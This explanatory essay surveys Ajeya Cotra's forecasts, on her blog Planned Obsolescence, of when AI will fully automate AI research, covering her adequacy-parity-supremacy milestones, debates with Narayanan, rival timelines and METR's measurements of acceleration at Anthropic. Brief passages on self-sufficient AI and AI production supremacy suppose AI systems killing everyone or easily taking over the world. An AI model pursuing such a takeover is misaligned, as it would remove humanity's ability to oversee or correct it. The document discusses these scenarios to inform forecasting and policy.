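# Automating AI research as the key milestone: Ajeya Cotra's Planned Obsolescence

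## Why Cotra plans around the automation of AI research

*Planned Obsolescence* is a blog about the future of artificial intelligence and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper started it in 2023. Since 2026 its main subject has been the automation of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Cotra considers AI's ability to do this work without people the most important milestone, both for forecasting AI's effects on the world and for deciding how to prepare. AI now improves about as fast as some thousands of human researchers can improve it, a limit that would disappear once AI could do the work without them.

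In their launch announcement, Piper and Cotra explained that much of their thinking about AI was in long technical reports or had never been written down. They wanted to reach people beyond LessWrong and the EA Forum, discussion sites whose readers already knew the arguments about AI risk. AI that does AI research was one of several themes in the early posts. The summaries in the blog's podcast edition also cover economic growth, the deaths that too much caution about AI could cause, and how far language models had exceeded experts' expectations. After Cotra's post of 10 October 2023, the publishing platform Ghost lists only two more posts before the end of 2024, both by a guest, Luca Righetti, who wrote in August and November 2024 about tests for dangerous AI capabilities. Cotra revived the blog in 2026 and has written most of it alone since. In the meantime she had moved from the foundation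 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where she led grantmaking on technical AI safety in 2024, to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Her recent record as a forecaster is good. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* reports that she came third in a contest to predict AI progress over 2025.

Humans in general are the ones in danger of obsolescence. In the first post, *What we're doing here*, Cotra set out to think ahead to a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions, which the blog calls the obsolescence regime. The regime is defined by who makes those decisions, so people could keep their jobs and titles under it. Cotra has since described one form it might take, in which company heads are in charge on paper but must let their AI make every decision because every competitor does the same.

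Cotra was already well known for a 169-page report she wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, which forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the report on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives its results as a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. Cotra no longer holds those dates. By late 2025 she expected that in the early 2030s AI would probably outdo the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely from a computer. She has also changed what she forecasts. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the whole world, so an observer could confirm it only after those effects had happened. In January 2026 Cotra was instead forecasting when the leading AI developer could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its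 rate of progress. She expects the worldwide effects to follow from that event, so forecasting it gives warning of them.

### From Good's explosion to a loop of delegation

Cotra's *AIs accelerating AI research* (2023) starts from an argument that the early computer scientist I. J. Good made in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

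Cotra pointed out that this account splits history into two phases. In the first, humans do all the AI research, progress is steady, and a forecaster can extrapolate from past rates. The second begins, with little warning, when somebody builds a superintelligence that takes over all the research at once and makes years of progress in days or weeks.

Cotra thought this picture was "probably too all-or-nothing". GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could not take over AI research, but it could write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs. Several machine-learning researchers she knew were already giving it simple tasks and told her they got meaningfully more done. One put off all coding work for six hours when ChatGPT went down. This evidence is thin because it comes from a few acquaintances reporting on their own productivity, and Cotra offered it as anecdote. The rest of her argument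 depends on whether the same held more broadly. If it did, the explosion could start long before any superintelligence existed.

Researchers would start by delegating a small part of their work to today's models, making it somewhat easier to build the next generation. That generation could handle harder and more varied tasks, so researchers would delegate more, and the generation after that would arrive sooner still. They would keep delegating whatever they usefully could until, if nothing fundamental blocked the process, humans had no work left to do and a research community made up entirely of AIs continued at an inhuman pace.

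In Good's version, the machine that begins the explosion already beats people at everything, so full automation of AI research isn't a separate milestone. Cotra's loop needs only systems that are good enough at AI research, and it reaches full automation of that research on the way to superintelligence. This gives forecasters an intermediate milestone to predict, with visible stages before it. It also means that anyone who predicted the date of an AI achievement by assuming humans would do all the research should move that date earlier. Cotra's example in 2023 was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI had not yet achieved.

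The post on Planned Obsolescence gives Cotra's view that the full obsolescence regime would probably arrive "soon after" AI had entirely automated AI research. A companion post, *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, argues that once a lab has AI that can fully replace its employees, it can multiply its workforce 100,000 times over, and that if those AIs do AI research, they could produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year. The blog's timetable therefore leaves perhaps a year or less between the day human AI researchers become dispensable and the day people in general do. However, the estimate of under a year covers only the step from automated research to superhuman systems. For AI to then make the world's important decisions, either people must hand those decisions over or AI must take them, and much of the later dispute is about this second step.

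### Why not "AGI"

Most public AI forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term Cotra thinks has become too watered down to be useful. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she described a panel she had been on the year before at DealBook, a conference in New York, with about ten members, mostly venture capitalists and technologists. The moderator asked whether AGI, defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight panelists raised their hands, but Cotra did not, because she expected it to take somewhat longer. A few questions later, the moderator asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the next ten years. Eight of the ten said it would create more, and Cotra was again not among them.

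It is hard to hold both views. If AI can do everything a person can do by 2030, then employers will have no tasks that require a human in the second half of those ten years. The panellists could have reconciled their answers by supposing that customers will pay for a human touch or that firms will adopt the technology slowly, but they did not try. When Cotra pressed some of them, they backed away from the definition, asking what AGI really means and whether we kind of have it already. This is Cotra's recollection of one small panel, so it is weak evidence of how common the confusion is. But it does show that someone can forecast "AGI by 2030" and convey almost nothing about what they expect to happen.

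Cotra thinks this causes a practical problem. People who believe that AGI is already here, or will arrive next year, see that little has changed. They conclude that AGI isn't very important and expect the next 25 years to bring roughly as much change as the last 25 did. Cotra sees a good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. People with these two outlooks may give the same date for AGI, but they disagree about how much AI will speed up science, technology and physical industry. Wiblin told her that informed people's estimates of this differ by a factor of a thousand or more, with some expecting AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual economic growth and others expecting growth to peak above 1,000% a year.

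Cotra looks for the event that would set off the acceleration, if it happens. In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she named AI research and AI production as the two domains likely to set the pace for all others. AI production covers the chips, factories, equipment and power plants that AI runs on. Farming or finance could be fully automated without improving the next AI system. When AI does most AI research, the field in effect has millions of researchers instead of thousands, and the systems they produce can then learn the work of every other sector. AI research comes before AI production because it is mostly software.

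The milestone is also harder to redefine loosely than "AGI", because it depends on what would happen to progress if the people who do a particular job left. Enthusiasts cannot easily declare that it has already been reached while the companies still depend on their engineers. Cotra herself says the threshold of a quarter is arbitrary, but it at least lets people disagree precisely.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Cotra proposed another replacement for AGI, the point when a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. She thought this plausible within five to ten years. The milestone is easy to picture, and it matters for the risk of extinction because AI systems that still needed people could not survive killing everyone. But in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra conceded that it would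 come late and that weaker milestones are probably more relevant to policy. It also depends on robots. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, mainly because he thinks physical machines take far longer to become cheap, durable and repairable than anyone expects. Six years earlier, he had written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, and they still are not. His doubts apply much more to AI production than to AI research, which doesn't depend on robots.

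### Narayanan's case for slow effects

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the paper *AI as Normal Technology*, offers the most developed alternative to Cotra's outlook. He and Cotra debated their views in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in *Asterisk* magazine in April 2025. Narayanan makes two claims that bear on Cotra's milestone in different ways.

Narayanan thinks a system that books travel or drives a car has to meet failures in real conditions to learn from them. Its developers must wait for that experience to build up, and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. He thinks AI can learn to handle odd cases without engineers writing code for each one, but that much of this learning has to take place in real organisations doing real tasks, which limits how fast AI can develop. The harm a mistake can do also matters. Tools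 that write research reports were already more useful to him than agents that shop on the web, because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase.

Narayanan also argues that adoption will be slow. Jobs are bundles of tasks and companies are larger bundles, so when AI takes over some tasks, people redefine the job around whatever AI cannot yet do. He agrees with Cotra that firms are heading for a world in which none can compete without AI, which he compares to running a company today without the internet. But he expects the change to take decades, and predicts that the effect on the rest of society will be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". If he is right, fully automating AI research would be a large event for the industry but a poor milestone for everyone else to plan around.

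History gives this view some weight, and Cotra, who disagrees with it, has set out the reasoning fairly. The richest economies have grown at about 2% a year for a century or more. Electricity, television, computers and the internet did not visibly raise that rate, though someone could have argued persuasively that each would bring explosive change. Cotra's side looks further back, to a time when growth was perhaps 0.1% a year, and concludes that growth need not stay at 2%.

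In reply to Narayanan, Cotra says she fears that AI companies will use their AI mainly for AI research and hardware research, and earn just enough from products to keep investors interested. They might not bother to build a great personal assistant, for example, because that would be hard now and much easier after an explosion in capabilities. Effects on the outside world would then be "back-loaded", with few for some years and then a great many at once, leaving too little time for a policy response. She also thinks the pace of adoption bears on Narayanan's question of when AI will have reached every job, which depends on the most cautious users, such as those in medicine or law. Her own question is where the first explosive consequence will appear, and regulation and customers' preferences don't hold back harmful uses the way they hold back helpful ones.

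Cotra has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether AI can come to do AI research. Narayanan's speed limit should constrain AI research less than almost any other work. An AI company is a real organisation doing real tasks, so it can try its models on its own engineers, and a failed experiment usually just wastes some computing time. The limit is a stronger objection to her account of what happens next. She worries that skill from internal use and simulated environments will transfer to the world at large, so that a model with ten million practice runs on video games might need only ten thousand examples of a lawyer's work to become a lawyer. Narayanan called her concern fair but unlikely to come true, because he believes much of the learning has to happen through deployment. He agreed that some executives have openly stated the strategy she describes, but he thinks they have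 had to put far more effort into products than they had hoped, perhaps reluctantly.

He also objected in principle to planning for a sudden change. He said that if the danger may arrive with no observable build-up, the case for costly preparation has the same structure as a warning that aliens might land tomorrow. In his view, people who want governments to intervene should name something measurable that would rise beforehand.

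Cotra named something. Suppose outsiders could see how AI companies use their own systems, including their internal trials of productivity, and saw them quickly giving AI the authority of a team leader, control of purchasing decisions and large sums of money. Narayanan answered that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. He agreed that several other findings would move him too. Cotra proposed most of them, though the idea of a real-world skill developed in a laboratory was his own:

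- strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations of the real world;
- an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell;
- a real-world skill such as driving, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that developers had produced wholly or mostly in a laboratory;
- a general personal assistant, in 2025 or 2026, that worked well enough out of the box for him to want to use it.

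By 2026 Cotra could cite coding agents that ran for long periods and directed their own subagents. This is progress towards automated research, but it hardly affects the findings on this list, because coding has plentiful data and its mistakes do little harm.

Cotra and Narayanan both most value evidence from inside the AI companies, which publish little of it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data consists mainly of capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much work AI has taken over, or whether it speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Narayanan said he would support transparency measures that let outsiders see whether companies were using their AI mainly for AI research. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that it would be very powerful if a sceptic as well known as Narayanan looked at such data and announced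 that the acceleration was real and dangerous.

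## How the milestone is defined and when it is expected

In her January 2026 predictions on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. "Full" overstates this a little, because people could still be responsible for almost a quarter of the company's pace. Cotra pictured human researchers setting broad goals, each worth several person-years of work, such as finding training algorithms that learn from less data. Thousands of AI agents would then run dozens of experiments across hundreds of chips.

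In April, Cotra (2026) warned in *Six milestones for AI automation* that definitions matter more as the event gets closer. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median wait, the time by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Two people who forecast 2028 and 2031 may disagree only about how to define the event. Her own figure of 25% was one arbitrary choice among many, so she described three levels of automation that don't depend on picking a number.

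### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A field reaches adequacy when removing all humans would reduce its output by less than 100%, because machines alone could then make some progress, however slow and clumsy. Farming hasn't reached this point. If everyone stopped farming tomorrow, output would fall by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters don't till or harvest by themselves. The same was true in the year 1000, when farmers had far fewer machines, and Cotra thinks it is true of every major sector of the economy.

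AI research reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing the humans. People may still be better at many important parts of the work at that point, so losing them would also slow the field a lot. Supremacy comes when removing the humans would raise productivity. Chess has already reached this stage. A person paired with a chess program can draw against another program by accepting their own program's choice on every move, but anyone who wanted the most wins per dollar would leave the person out.

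The loss from removing humans and the loss from removing machines need not add up to 100%. Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, and they would fall by 100% without people, a total of more than 190%. The two hypotheticals are separate, and most of the same crop is lost in both because farming requires both people and machines.

The two slowdowns can also add up to less than 100%. If people and AIs could do most of the same work, each could cover for the other, and removing either would slow research only a little. This might be true of AI research if computing power for experiments were the scarce input. Cotra places her 25% definition somewhat beyond parity, which is right as long as removing the AIs would slow the company by more than a quarter. If removing them would slow it by only a fifth, the company could meet the 25% definition without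 having reached parity.

### From AI research to AI production

In January, Cotra thought that handing all AI R&D to AIs would more or less stop it. In April she was less sure, but she still thought that even very large teams of agents would probably get stuck and that progress would end within weeks. She thought it possible that tens of thousands of existing coding agents, leaving notes for one another and writing a lot of terrible code, might advance the frontier a little over some years. She wouldn't have been "totally shocked" to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy.

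In April, Cotra forecast on Planned Obsolescence that AI research would reach adequacy in the next couple of years and that parity could follow a couple of years later. She expected supremacy within a year of parity. The resulting AIs could probably learn new skills, such as operating robots, mining ore and making semiconductors, from far less data than today's systems need. Automating AI production would then mostly depend on putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

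Cotra's highest milestone is supremacy in AI production. It requires such a wide range of physical and scientific skills that she thinks it would imply supremacy in almost any physical contest with an objective result, from launching something into space to terraforming a planet. By then, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

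Self-sufficient AI, a population of AIs that could survive and grow without humans, comes lower down. It requires somewhat more than adequacy in AI production, because a chip industry that barely functioned without people might still make fewer chips than wore out. The AIs would have to maintain power plants and buildings, and replace the chips they run on. At first they could run more copies of themselves by shrinking their models, but eventually they would need quartz mines, chip factories and new technology.

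Self-sufficiency also depends on what people have let AI do. A system with all the necessary skills might not qualify if humans still did the physical work at power stations. Planned Obsolescence treats this as an advantage of the definition. Cotra expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate themselves within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future. She thought self-sufficient AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years.

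### Rival forecasts

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the chance of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, almost double an earlier estimate of about 15%. He warns that these guesses are unstable. His forecast is hard to compare directly with Cotra's because her only dated probability is for the end of 2026, though she too thinks full automation is much more likely over the next three to five years than in 2026.

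The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower event that it calls the automated coder. This is the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is essentially Cotra's parity, applied to coding alone, and it should arrive before parity in AI research as a whole. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates, on the assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

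| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three share a model and a body of evidence, but their medians are more than two years apart. One of their simpler methods shows why. It extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, expected the part above 1 to double every five months, and took 20 as the uplift of an automated coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

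The starting value is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees, who may well overestimate the uplift, reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay Kokotajlo's date by about a year.

In November the group sharply shortened its timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company would rather rely on such AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. This is a demanding version of parity in AI research, which Cotra had thought in April might be about four years away. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving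 before 2029.

The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra, too, would probably now consider her April dates too late. She wrote in November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that on a naive reading the assessment pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

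### The time-horizon forecast

Many of these dates are based on time horizons. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. When Cotra made her January predictions, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and two more doublings would have given about 19 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth looked faster, so her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

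That forecast looked wrong within two months. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that by March she found it implausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

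Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had estimated rather than measured the human time for many of them. She put more weight on how many of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours Opus 4.6 could solve. It solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. Other agents had written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months.

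Cotra's forecasts for 2025 erred in both directions. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in her forecast and badly underestimated the annual revenue of the leading AI companies, predicting about $17 billion when it reached $30.5 billion, though part of that miss may come from a starting figure that was too low. So a reader can't correct for her mistakes just by moving all her dates earlier.

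In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra kept her estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2026 at 10%. Other forecasters, including some who usually expect faster progress than she does, had told her that this was a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right to her again. She still thought full automation would be hard to achieve, because AI R&D also takes research judgment and creativity, at which AI was worse than human researchers. But she could no longer find a solid trend showing that it wouldn't happen soon.

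### Do long projects split into short ones?

Cotra's other reason for doubting the old trend is that longer projects are easier to divide. People can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on what the last one found. A simple browser game that takes a day to build is a little easier to split, though the game logic and graphics affect each other. A month's work often goes faster with several people on separate parts, and managers nearly always divide projects that take years. On this view, few tasks are inherently a year long. Similarly, a hundred-question arithmetic test for children is long, but anyone who can answer one question in thirty seconds can finish it.

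If this held completely, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on software projects of any size. Some would divide up the project and others would do the pieces, and with good records, no single agent would have to remember the whole project. The measured horizon would then jump from weeks to years even if the agents' underlying ability improved little. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which grows much more slowly than the time one person would need when work can be done in parallel.

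Cotra doubts that dividing long projects into small tasks for AI agents will fully work. People on a project benefit from an overall understanding of it that is never recorded in the task tracker, and dividing a six-month project into tasks that don't require that understanding might take two months. Some work may not divide at all, such as a mathematician's year spent on one hard conjecture. But agents are cheap and persistent enough to write far more documentation than any human team would.

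The argument is more convincing for software than for research. A software team can write a specification and test each piece against it, but researchers often need the result of one step before they can choose the next. They may not discover for months that they chose a bad direction. An AI company could therefore automate nearly all its coding and still need people to choose its experiments.

### What tests showed in late 2026

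Greenblatt made a similar distinction, expecting AI to reach horizons of years or even decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. METR's results from November fit this well. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, largely because it did well on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was uncertain but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI R&D. That judgment, made in September before METR's larger study of Anthropic, is the most direct evidence against full automation by the end of the year. A forecaster who gave full automation a 10% chance expected it not to happen, so its absence would not show that the forecast was wrong.

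On 20 November, METR updated its measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is ordinary work for an AI researcher, so this failure matters more than its small place in the test might suggest.

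Two reanalyses tested how reliable the trend is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, and outsiders can't test for this without more of METR's data.

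The technologist and writer Ramez Naam objects that even a sound benchmark trend is weak evidence about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work doubled about every four months, the recent pace of METR's trend, they would be about 20 months behind. Naam argues that they are growing more slowly than that and that the gap is widening. His figures are a good reason not to read a date for full automation off METR's chart, though they don't test Cotra's forecast, which was about METR's own kind of software task at a 50% success rate. Lifland and his co-authors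 had conceded in August that no one knows which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, addressed Cotra's question more directly by testing models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard Epoch applies to people. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's work. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

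Epoch doesn't train frontier models, so this isn't a test of AI R&D. But an AI company that had fired its researchers would need its AIs to plan research projects, which is part of the work Epoch gave the models. Together with METR's results, this is good evidence that the best public models fall short of the 25% definition. It is little evidence about adequacy, because a large team of agents could reach adequacy while doing every task worse than an employee would.

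### Could adequacy pass unnoticed?

Cotra thinks that when AIs can first just barely do research alone, companies probably won't hand their research over to them, because they will get far more done by keeping their staff. A company could run a trial by giving a team of agents some computing power and a research goal, then leaving them alone for several months. Success would be good evidence that AIs can do research alone, but failure would be only weak evidence that they can't. Cotra's example of AIs that just barely qualify involves tens of thousands of agents working for years, and no company is likely to use that much computing power to find out whether they make a little progress.

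Missing the moment of adequacy would do little harm by itself, because Cotra expects the acceleration to come around parity. But it would weaken her forecast that parity will come a couple of years after adequacy, because nobody will know when to start counting. Parity is hypothetical too, but there is more evidence to judge it by. Researchers can compare their work with and without AI, as METR's study did, and managers can say whether they would rather lose their engineers or their AIs.

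## How automated research would speed up AI progress

METR gathered evidence of this kind inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. It sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's 5 November assessment. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Cotra works at METR but had no part in this project and did not see the unredacted report.

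METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In her post, Cotra describes the baseline as the previous twelve months, but METR used a longer period.

### What METR measured

The estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing described in the notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It places each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability on one scale, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

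METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as during the baseline period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

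METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues apply that 80% to the extra 0.9 in the total speed-up of 1.9 times, and calculate that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. But METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Some researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

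Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it could help other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. The redactions make the 80% figure harder to check than the 1.9 figure, because METR published the AECI chart.

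METR does not appear to have wanted to find a large effect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

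### Was it AI?

Progress on the public version of the index has sped up before. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to be a plausible cause.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment by looking at each company separately. The 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's scores show nothing like it at that time. Anthropic's scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025, a change about as large as OpenAI's, and then followed a roughly straight line, as OpenAI's had. So each company has sped up once. Perhaps Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning later,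 and its coding agents contributed little to its speed-up.

This is a serious alternative, and it is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. METR's 80% figure addresses a different question, why progress is still fast a year later. But a better training method can also keep progress fast for a long time, as OpenAI's straight line shows. Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

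The shape of the curve could help decide between the two explanations. A single change of method should bend the line once and then leave it straight, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should make it steeper and steeper. *dprkay's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user dprkay (2026), redraws METR's chart in several ways and finds that the scores also fit a sudden jump with the model Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before. dprkay's interpretation is that Anthropic progressed about 1.5 times as fast as usual for much of 2026 and reached double speed only recently, which would favour AI as the cause. However, the error bars are so large that dprkay thinks the pattern could also be noise. Hiring is another possible cause, since two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned it and one thought it was the biggest factor.

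It is therefore fairly clear that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, but much less clear how much of this is due to AI. Cotra starts her calculation from METR's judgment on both points.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

On 6 November, Cotra argued that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more. She measures overall capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers researchers have found. A compute multiplier is an improvement in algorithms that has the same effect as increasing training compute. For example, a new method that reaches the old result with half the training compute has a multiplier of 2.

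Because the two parts multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose training compute normally supplies a share *s* of the growth in capability and continues at its old rate. The compute multipliers supply the rest, 1 − *s*. To double the total, they have to supply 2 − *s*, so they must grow faster by a factor of

(2 − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

This formula is a reconstruction. Cotra's main text gives only the result, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times on "reasonable assumptions". The formula reproduces her range, yielding 2.5 if training compute supplies a third of normal growth and 3 if it supplies half. She then uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

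Finding compute multipliers takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra combines the two with a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If the two inputs are equally important, each has a power of one half. Multiplying labour by nine then only triples the rate of discovery, as long as experiment compute grows no faster than it otherwise would. The labour uplift therefore has to be the square of the speed-up in compute multipliers, which gives Cotra her range of 4 to 9.

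The answer depends heavily on the inputs. In the table below, the low end of each range assumes that training compute supplies a third of normal growth, and the high end assumes half. If labour counts for only a third of research effort, the labour uplift needed is the cube of the increase in research effort instead of the square.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in compute multipliers | Labour uplift if labour counts for half | Labour uplift if labour counts for a third |
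|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 | 3.0–4.1 |
| 1.7 | 2.05–2.4 | 4.2–5.8 | 8.6–14 |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6.3–9 | 16–27 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 16–25 | 64–125 |

METR would not have been surprised by either 1.3 or 3, and that uncertainty alone means the uplift could be anywhere from about 2 to about 25, even if labour counts for half. The calculation also assumes that a point on AECI always corresponds to the same proportional increase in effective compute. If recent models gained points with smaller increases in effective compute, for example because developers trained them on tasks like those in the benchmarks, the required uplift would be smaller.

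Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each new compute multiplier takes more work than the last. In the past, hiring and new chips made up for this and kept progress steady. If compute multipliers grow at 2.5 times their normal rate for six months, researchers get through fifteen months' worth of ideas, but the company has had only six months to hire people and buy chips. AI has to make up for the missing nine months of growth in research effort, and the gap widens for as long as the faster pace lasts.

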